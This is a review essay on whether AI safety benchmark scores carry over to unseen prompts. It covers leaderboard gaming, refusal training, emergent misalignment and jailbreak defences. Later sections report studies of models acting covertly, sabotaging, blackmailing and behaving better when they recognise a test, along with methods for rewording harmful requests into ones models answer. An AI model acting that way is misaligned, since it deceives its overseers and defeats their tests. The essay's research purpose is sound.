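Under the worst-case theory, scores on the standard image benchmarks should have become unreliable long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after nearly ten years of intensive reuse. They built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively, using the original sources and labelling instructions, and ran old and new models on them.

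Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptation to the old test sets had caused the drop, the gains should have been smaller on the new ones, because later models had had more chances to adapt.

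Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. When they chose the images that the most crowd workers had matched to the label, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. When they instead matched the original's level of agreement among workers, it was about 12 points lower. They concede that their argument doesn't rule out reuse having inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would produce the same ranking.

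*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings across Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches over training settings, which can end up choosing a setting that generalises worse than one they preferred earlier. This did not happen at all in about 60% of runs, and repeated cross-validation reduced it substantially in the rest.

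There are two proposed explanations for why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are unknowingly running the Ladder. Mania and colleagues point to similarity between models. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies alone. Both explanations could be true, and Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one over the other.

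### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

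Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard, and Google tested 10. To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

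The organisers, Arena, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but picking the best of several submissions turns noise into a higher score. The size of the effect is harder to determine. The paper by Singh and colleagues gives two incompatible results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure seems more believable for the effect of noise alone, because its simulation started from real votes.

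Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that some variants really are better, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. Suppose half of the hundred candidates have a true failure rate of 3% and the other half 7%. On 200 prompts, the winner will almost certainly be one of the 3% models, a real improvement over the average of 5%. But its expected measured failure rate is about 0.7%, still far below its true rate of 3%.

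Arena's strongest defence is that new users keep voting after release, so any gain from luck fades. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Scores on a fixed list of safety prompts get no such correction unless someone writes new prompts.

### Small tests, rare failures and attackers

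Image benchmarks are reassuring partly because they are large. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 ImageNet images are enough to measure 257,397 models to within one percentage point, if nobody adapts the models to the scores. With 200 safety prompts, the measured failure rate of a single model whose true rate is 5% is off by more than one percentage point about 42% of the time, even before anyone selects models by their scores.

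Stable rankings offer limited reassurance about safety because a decision to release a model depends on how often it fails. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place on the new test, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. Harder images probably explain the rise, but a safety team would still have had to revise its estimate of the failure rate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that safety benchmarks already inform decisions about which models to release.

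When failures are rare, candidate models soon reach perfect or near-perfect scores, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. If 100 independent candidates each fail on 2% of inputs, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes all 200 test prompts. The developer then cannot tell from the perfect score that the model still fails on 2% of inputs.

Safety tests also tend to report several numbers, such as refusals by topic, resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals of harmless requests. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that reporting several criteria undermines the Ladder's protection. Few submissions set a record on a single score, but far more can be best under some weighting of several criteria, and each of these reveals something about the test. In the worst case, the required test set size grows exponentially with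 the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √*k* for *k* submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria, by submitting random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. When it showed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the share rose to 95%. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

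Repeated tuning also exploits flaws in the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records in which a model has to judge whether an agent's behaviour was safe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with how often it is right when it answers "unsafe". Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A developer who kept tuning a filter for that score could drift towards flagging everything, and testing on new prompts would not reveal this if they were scored the same way.

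The theory doesn't cover attackers, because Thresholdout and the Ladder estimate only the average failure rate on new prompts from the same source as the test.

### Measurements close to safety testing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much repeated tuning lowers a reported safety failure rate. The closest is a check in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a paper on a method for getting models to report hidden behaviours. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 training steps and chose the one that scored best on a bank of 100 prompts, which was also their test set. To check this choice, they split the bank 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one part and scoring it on the other. In all seven settings, the held-out scores matched those from choosing on the whole bank. This is mildly reassuring about choosing checkpoints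 this way, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very highly correlated, so the result may not hold for more varied candidates.

Results from other areas are less reassuring. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that raise a benchmark score. Always taking the best of several versions produced much better agents, but their scores overstated how good they were. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, and whose scores depend on the instruction that precedes the text. Most of the published scores were above the model's median score across plausible instructions. A developer who reports the score from the instruction that worked best during development would produce this pattern without meaning to.

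Developers could measure this inflation on their own candidates. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the test items in half, chooses a checkpoint on one half and compares its gain over the final checkpoint on both halves. Any extra gain on the half used for choosing estimates the inflation. One of the study's selection methods uses no answers and chooses by how far checkpoints agree with one another on the test prompts, which makes it true transduction through selection instead of training.

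## Training experiments in which researchers control what the model has seen

Outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on, so they can't tell from a released model's score what produced it. Researchers can find out by training copies of one model on material they choose, then running the same tests on the copies and the original. If only the training differs, it caused the difference in scores. How much researchers can infer about unseen inputs depends on how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

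### Two parts of one benchmark

A random split of one list leaves the test prompts very similar to the training prompts. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) used such a split to test ABS-Align, a new form of refusal training. In many models, refusal depends on a small set of neurons, which anyone who has the weights can disable. ABS-Align switches these neurons off step by step during training, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse, and then restores them at the end.

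Stronger refusal training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured this with the XSTest benchmark's 250 harmless prompts, which contain alarming words such as "kill" or "rob". They trained on a random 150 and tested on the other 100. The training set also included 1,000 safety examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and 850 ordinary instructions. A failure on the test prompts is a wrongful refusal, so the test doesn't measure whether the model complies with harmful requests.

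| Model | Wrongful refusals before, of 100 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 3 | 1 |

These changes are very small. Even if the four-prompt improvement for Llama-3-8B means that four prompts improved and none got worse, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The results suggest that the training did not make wrongful refusal much worse on prompts like these.

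A random split of XSTest can show that a model has learned more than the exact training prompts, but because the test prompts come from the same pool, the score is good evidence only about XSTest. Nearly every test prompt has close relatives in the training set. If XSTest consisted of families of five, a test prompt would have at least one relative among the 150 training prompts about 98% of the time. Putting each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set would remove this advantage. Another defence, Deep Refusal, wrongly refused 48 of the same 100 prompts, but the comparison with ABS-Align is fair only if Deep Refusal was also trained on part of XSTest.

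For harmful requests, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used test material that was less similar to the training data. SORRY-Bench rewrites 440 unsafe requests in various styles, and they tested ten of these styles without training on any of them. Average compliance fell from 42% to 13% for Gemma, from 48% to 18% for Llama-3-8B, from 53% to 33% for the smaller Llama and from 69% to 27% for Qwen. So the training carried over to new styles of request, though the smaller Llama and Qwen still complied with more than a quarter of the requests.

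### One source against three others

In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) report results both on test prompts from the same data set as the training prompts and on outside benchmarks. They took 2,000 harmful prompts from the training part of a public Anthropic data set and paired each with a refusal and a harmful reply, so that training could favour the refusal. They took another 217 prompts from the test part of that data set for testing. The outside benchmarks were JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three lists of harmful requests by other researchers.

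Chae and colleagues compared four attacks for obtaining the harmful replies from a model, including their own refusal-aware injection. The table gives the failure rates of Alpaca, an older model with weak safety training.

| Source of the harmful replies | Same source | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 10.14% | 52% | 34.38% | 54.04% |
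| GPTFuzzer | 5.06% | 46% | 31.25% | 43.08% |
| Emulated disalignment | 0.46% | 19% | 11.25% | 13.27% |
| Refusal ablation | 0.46% | 23% | 13.75% | 11.73% |
| Refusal-aware injection | 0.46% | 15% | 7.19% | 7.88% |

Models trained on three of the training sets each have one failure in 217 on the same-source test. That result gives a developer no reason to prefer any of them, yet on HarmBench one fails nearly twice as often as another. The average that Chae and colleagues publish for each model obscures this difference because it combines the same-source score with those from the three outside benchmarks. For refusal-aware injection, the published average is 7.63%, while the outside benchmarks alone average 10%.

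Alpaca already had a carry-over gap of 42 percentage points before this training, so the outside prompts were much harder to begin with. The best model's gap of 14.5 points on JailbreakBench therefore can't be taken as the size of a shortcut. The proportional fall in the failure rate is a better sign, and it was 95% on prompts from the same source and between 71% and 85% on outside prompts. But this pattern does not hold for every model. When Chae and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on data from their method, the failure rate fell by a third on the same source (16.59% to 11.06%) and by half or more on each outside benchmark, so these numbers show no sign of a shortcut in Mistral.

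The outside benchmarks were also not entirely new to the experiment, because Chae and colleagues had used one of them, JailbreakBench, to compare settings of their injection method before using the method to make training data. They were measuring the strength of the attack on another model, so the effect on the later scores is probably small.

### Refusals that carry over too far

A model can achieve a low failure rate on outside benchmarks of harmful requests by following a bad rule, such as refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, propose a mechanism that pushes models toward refusing too much. Harmful training prompts usually contain a lot of harmless material. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but the model sees them paired with a refusal and learns to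 associate them with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each training prompt. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless remainder at three levels, from a plain paraphrase to a version that could drop any of the original people, things and actions. The researchers trained a Llama 3 variant that rarely refuses anything, so almost all its later refusals came from this training.

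| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training prompt without its harmful part | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals become rarer as the wording moves away from the training prompts, most clearly in the last column. Xue and colleagues also trained a second model, Llama 2, on refusals only and compared its internal activity on harmless questions. Measured this way, the questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered were.

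Safety training could also make the model refuse many harmless requests. When the harmless part of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 variant's compliance with the harmful requests in JailbreakBench fell from 80% to zero, but its refusals on a standard test of school mathematics problems rose from zero to 96%. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers reduced those refusals to 1%, though the model then complied with 3% of the JailbreakBench requests. It still refused 59% of the harmless prompts in a hard benchmark of borderline requests, up from 17% before training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, which is crude, but errors of that kind can't account for differences this large.

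The harmless examples worked well only when they were close to the triggers. When Xue and colleagues used the versions with elements dropped, refusals on a set of everyday questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Examples that trained the model to answer, like those that trained it to refuse, had the strongest effect on prompts similar to them.

### Behaviour tied to its training context

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, use the term conditionalisation for cases where a trained behaviour depends on some feature of the training context. For example, a behaviour is conditionalised to a sentence if the model shows it much more strongly when that sentence is present than across varied prompts without it. The sentence can be unrelated to the behaviour.

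In one setup, a model learned two traits at once, such as answering in French and answering playfully. Putting the same irrelevant sentence before every training prompt weakened or removed some of the traits on prompts without it. In another setup, with Spanish and capital letters as the traits, irrelevant sentences surprisingly made the traits carry over better. Most of the runs used small models and a single random seed, so it is hard to say when conditionalisation will be strong. In safety training, a fixed system message or a house style shared by all the training scenarios could similarly weaken good behaviour on prompts that lack it.

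A larger set of experiments shows how conditionalisation can mislead a safety test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For instance, training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user can lead it to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with many good ones.

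Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat replies, then asked them eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. When a system message told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the rise.

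The order of training did not change the basic result. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour could look well behaved on the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code. In a milder experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

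None of the test questions had been in the training data. The good behaviour extended well beyond the chat examples that taught it, but not to prompts that resembled the bad examples, which the standard test did not include. The researchers had deliberately trained these models on bad examples, which limits the comparison with commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues note that the remedies often lowered the failure rate even on prompts that resembled the bad examples, so they may still be worth using.

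Measuring a prompt's distance from the training prompts by wording alone may miss some of the prompts that bring bad behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* studies a related remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model will not show it unasked. The suppressed behaviour was more likely to return on prompts that put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training, and similarity of wording only partly predicted its return.

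### Learning from a few attacks

Under favourable conditions, a defence built from a handful of known attacks can protect against many new ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that developers cannot prevent every jailbreak but can react quickly to those they notice. In their benchmark, they give a defence a few successful examples of each of six attack strategies, then test it on new attacks that use the same strategies and on altered variants. Neither test set reuses the harmful requests from the training set.

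The best defence used a language model to generate about 1,000 further examples from a single observed example of each attack strategy, and trained an input filter on them. This reduced the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% on average across three protected models, and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Almost all of the protection carried over to the variants, although they kept 16 times as large a share of their original success rate as the familiar attacks did.

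Filters that matched text patterns did nearly as well as the trained filter on familiar attacks but clearly worse on variants, as one would expect from rules tied to wording. For the trained filter, generating more examples per observed attack helped much more than using a stronger model to generate them.

The experiment was easier for the defence than deployment would be, for two reasons. Each variant modified a strategy that the defence had already seen, so the experiment did not test wholly new strategies. The harmless messages used to check for needless blocking also came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that had supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain why the filter blocked so few harmless messages. The protected models did not change, so the result concerns filters and supports safety training only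 indirectly.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) later obtained a similar result by training the model to reason about the basic operations from which jailbreaks are built. This reduced the success rate of three familiar attack types to below 5% and that of four unseen types to below 10%. The unseen types used operations that were not on the predefined list, so they were further from the training attacks than the variants in *Rapid Response* were. Together, these results suggest that a small pool of attacks limits a defence less if training expands the pool into many examples or teaches what the attacks have in common.

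### The anti-scheming experiment

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a study in which the test situations differed much more from the training ones than in earlier experiments. They studied scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developer's wishes while secretly pursuing something else. Current models don't sustain long schemes, so the teams measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

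The teams wrote a short specification for the models to follow. It forbids covert actions and strategic deception, tells the model to report any violation, and has it refuse and openly raise the problem if it cannot comply. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models already in public use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the experiment, sets out the procedure:

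1. The model works through training scenarios with the specification in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep the runs in which it acted openly and its reasoning referred to the specification.
3. They fine-tune the model on these runs with the specification removed, so that it has to recall the principles unaided.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning on similar scenarios and reward only the model's actions, never its reasoning.

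The training scenarios were narrow. In some, researchers gave the model a task and a rule, and the model could not finish the task without breaking the rule. The right response was to decline and explain why. Other scenarios looked almost the same but had an honest solution, so that a model that had learned to always refuse would not score perfectly. By the end of training, the model almost never took covert actions in these scenarios.

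Different researchers built the test scenarios, using different methods and with other uses in mind. The 26 evaluations had more than 180 environments and covered behaviours including sabotage, deliberate underperformance, cheating on tasks and misstating facts. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers read the reasoning behind every flagged run and counted only clear cases of intended deception. According to Hobbhahn, a looser count would roughly double all the rates, leaving the proportional fall about the same.

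Memorised scenarios can't explain a fall of that size, because the test environments were not in the training set. However, OpenAI says that both teams had the training and test sets, so someone could have used test scores to choose between versions of the training, which would make the test environments known prompts. Such selection could make the final rate lower than it would be on unseen inputs, but it seems unlikely to have produced a thirtyfold reduction in two models.

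The improvement also held up in two other trials. In one, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage another model. The anti-scheming training made it sabotage less and more openly, although the researchers could still find situations that brought out covert sabotage. In the other, they followed the anti-scheming training with coding practice that used over 100 times as much computing power. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate before anti-scheming training, and the share of runs in which the model cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%.

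A few of the remaining failures were odd. Sometimes a model ignored the specification, sometimes it quoted the rule against lying and lied anyway, and occasionally it invented a principle that told it to lie.

### How much recognition of tests explains

Hobbhahn points out that two lessons would carry over from the training scenarios to the test scenarios. The model might have learned not to deceive, which would be useful after release, or it might have learned to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty, which would be of little use.

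The training made models mention tests more often. Before it, about 2% of o3's runs included a statement that its alignment or honesty was being tested. Afterwards, the share was about 5% for both models. The share also rose without safety training, from 2% to 20.6% in a separate OpenAI model that received only ordinary capability training. A later study investigated where o3's recognition of tests came from.

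The researchers tested whether such thoughts affected behaviour by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. These rates come from runs selected for what the reasoning contained, so this 13% is a different measurement from o3's original 13%. The edits show that these remarks affected behaviour, which a correlation between awareness and good behaviour would not show.

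o3 mentioned a test in only 5% of runs, too few to account for the main result. If it had behaved perfectly in those runs and exactly as before in the rest, its rate would have fallen from 13% to about 12.4%. For recognition alone to bring the rate down to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of runs as tests, nearly always without saying so, and never deceive in them. The inserted remarks had a much weaker effect than that. However, a model's own unspoken recognition may affect its behaviour more than a sentence someone else puts into its reasoning, and the experiment had no way to remove that recognition.

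OpenAI also tested the model on conversations representative of what people ask ChatGPT. Many of the deceptions in these conversations are mundane, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. The training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 on the staged scenarios. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. The conversations may have looked less like tests, or ordinary chat may differ more from the training scenarios than the other staged tasks did.

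The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can improve behaviour in many situations it never included. It is weaker evidence about real use, where about half the deception remained in the one comparable measurement. Hobbhahn called it a small step in the right direction, and noted that this was the easy case because nobody had prompted or trained the models to resist the anti-scheming training.

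### Training close to the test and far from it

The anti-scheming experiment used one kind of training set, whereas *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares several, some very similar to the test and one quite different. The test averages results from three staged dilemmas in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Most of the work used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published these scenarios, so its pretraining data couldn't have included them.

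For the close arm, Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the distant arm, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, and the AI takes no other action. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Claude should have.

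| Further training | Amount of text | Failure rate on the close test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Close scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Close scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on difficult dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the failure rate by only a third. Including the AI's reasons for declining lowered it far more. Much less similar material did as well as the best of the similar material, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

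The held-out test was an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, even though the failure rate on the close test fell sharply. The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. They show these results in a chart and describe them in the text without giving rates.

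Of the experiments here, the close arm comes nearest to demonstrating a transductive shortcut, because the training produced an excellent test score without changing a broader measure. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training is risky because it makes the test less useful for finding misbehaviour. They still consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak.

When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final revision of the advice, the failure rate on the close test was 19%, hardly better than with no further training, so distance from the test alone does not explain why the advice worked. The two arms therefore differed in both the subject and the quality of their replies, and comparing them can't completely separate the two effects. In another experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail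 rate from 65% to 19%, again without training on blackmail scenarios.

Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in the sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, a finding that resembles conditionalisation. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model's earlier safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had taught it to associate good behaviour with the Claude character, and that outside that role it drew on what it had learned from stories about AI.

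A good result on the three dilemmas still leaves many situations untested. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic explored new simulated deployments and found four other kinds of failure, including altering records and hiding a code change.

In a last experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests fixed and varied the context around them. They trained Sonnet 4's base model with reinforcement learning on harmful requests, either all in plain chat or in a mixture where some of the same requests came with longer system messages and descriptions of tools. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the model never had to act on its own. Performance on the staged dilemmas still improved slightly faster with the mixture. Since the requests were the same, the more varied context is the likely cause.

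## Tests of released models on familiar and reworded prompts

Outside testers can check whether a released model's good behaviour carries over to unseen inputs by comparing its response to a prompt that has been public for years with its responses to new prompts that ask for the same thing. If the model refuses the published prompt but answers the new ones, its refusal depends on something more specific than what is being requested.

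It is much harder to tell why. If a prompt was published before the model's training ended, the developer could have trained on it, but outsiders can only infer whether it did. The new prompts may also be harder.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filter models, which label requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Young suggests contamination as a possible reason. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which makes them harder to recognise, and this could explain the whole drop. Nearly all the new prompts were also harmful, while about 500 of the public ones were harmless, so a filter that let everything through would score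 nearly 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. This difference explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because with 91% accuracy it must have caught over 80% of the harmful public prompts.

The 83-point gap in compliance that Wedd reports in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You* (2026) is even harder to interpret. A small Qwen model complied with 9 of 59 AdvBench prompts and 59 of 60 new ones, but the two sets contained different kinds of request. AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests, whereas the new prompts were robotics scenarios, some built from steps that are harmless on their own. Wedd also graded replies by keywords, a method that barely agreed with a language model's grading and counted empty replies as compliance. The gap therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Qwen had trained on AdvBench.

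Outside testers also usually test a whole product, which can include filters as well as the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an input filter stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. Counting the filtered prompts as refusals by the model would roughly double its number of refusals.

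### A thousand questions for each request

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They had a model without safety training answer each request, then gave GPT-4o the answers and asked it to write questions that would lead to them. They repeated this until they had 1,000 different questions per request. They did not ask GPT-4o for jailbreaks, and its questions are mostly short and ordinary. For comparison, they also had it write about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request.

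The researchers then put all of these to six models, and another model judged whether the replies were unsafe.

| Model | Original requests that got an unsafe reply, of 100 | Requests for which at least one of the 1,000 questions did | Average share of those questions | Average share of the paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 89 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 91 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
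| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 89 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 99 | 12.3% | 26.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 96 | 7.1% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 97 | 9.5% | 35.7% |

The summary published with Addepalli's talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* reports that GPT-4 complied with over 90% of reworded harmful requests, which is easy to misread. In the table, 89 of the 100 requests had at least one wording that drew an unsafe reply from GPT-4o, but the model replied safely to more than 96% of the individual questions. The first number matters more when the user is a determined attacker who can try a thousand wordings, and the second when it is an ordinary user who asks once or twice.

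The count of 89 is also sensitive to grading errors. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a safe reply by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged just 0.22% of safe replies, about 89 of 100 requests would have at least one "success" in 1,000 attempts, even if every reply were safe. This judge flagged 10.5% of the safe replies in a set labelled by people. It must have done much better on plain refusals, because when Addepalli and colleagues put each original request to GPT-4o 100 times, only three requests got any reply that the judge flagged as unsafe.

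False alarms at a rate of 0.22% can't explain all of these successes, since 68 of the requests had at least ten successful questions. In a separate, stricter test, Addepalli and colleagues counted a question only if at least three of four replies to it were unsafe. They still found a successful question for 82 of the 100 requests on GPT-4, and a successful paraphrase for 41. Repeating a question removes random errors, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

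Some of the questions also ask for less than the original requests did. One original request was for a Facebook post explaining how to bribe a university official. A Gemma model gave an unsafe reply to a question derived from it, but that question only asks what role an employee's relative plays in such bribery, which a journalist might ask. The judge compared each reply with the new question instead of the original request, so a success doesn't always mean that the model provided what it had refused before.

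Addepalli and colleagues infer from the table that GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen may have been trained on the JailbreakBench requests, because only these three models refused all of them. Results on the paraphrases give this idea some support. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B failed on the paraphrases about as often as on the originals, but the failure rate for the three newer models rose from zero to around 2%.

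But the compliance rate on the original wordings was zero, so rewording could only raise it. Even if the original wordings were no different from the paraphrases, GPT-4o would have had about a 9% chance of refusing all 100. All three models are less likely to have done so by chance, but the originals are also blunter than many of the paraphrases, and blunt requests are easier to refuse. Prior training on the requests is one of several possible explanations.

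### Newer models and other ways of rewording

GPT-4o and the other models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the leading models of late 2026. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, but its five models, which range from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current either.

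Zhou and colleagues took 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and made four new versions of each: a paraphrase produced by translating the text into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Averaged across the five models, the failure rate was 12.4% for the published wordings, 11.1% for the paraphrases, 12.5% for the translations, 10.5% for the mixtures and 7.9% for the indirect questions. If the models had learned to refuse the published wordings specifically, they should have failed clearly more often on the new versions. They didn't, except that GPT-4o mini failed more often in Chinese.

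Replies to individual requests changed more with wording than the averages show. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply in the published wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Randomness in the replies doesn't explain this, because Zhou and colleagues found no new failures in 370 requests when they ran the published wordings five times on two of the models. The effect also remained when they excluded versions that had drifted from the original intent.

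Adding four wordings can only increase the number of requests with at least one failure, so that number would have risen whether or not the published wording was special. The models also answered between 6% and 18% of the harmless prompts in XSTest as published but refused them in some other version. They seem to have been unstable near the boundary between answering and refusing, in both directions.

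Karne (2026) found a far larger effect in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* by varying only how openly a request states its aim. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, one of which was the published text. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne ran each version eight times on Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

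| Version | Requests answered, of 647 |
| --- | --- |
| Published wording | 60 |
| Blunt | 12 |
| Direct | 71 |
| Indirect | 340 |

An indirect request might be a milder one, as with some of the questions from Addepalli and colleagues, so Karne had the answers graded against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. Of these, 86% got at least one answer that two separate graders both called harmful.

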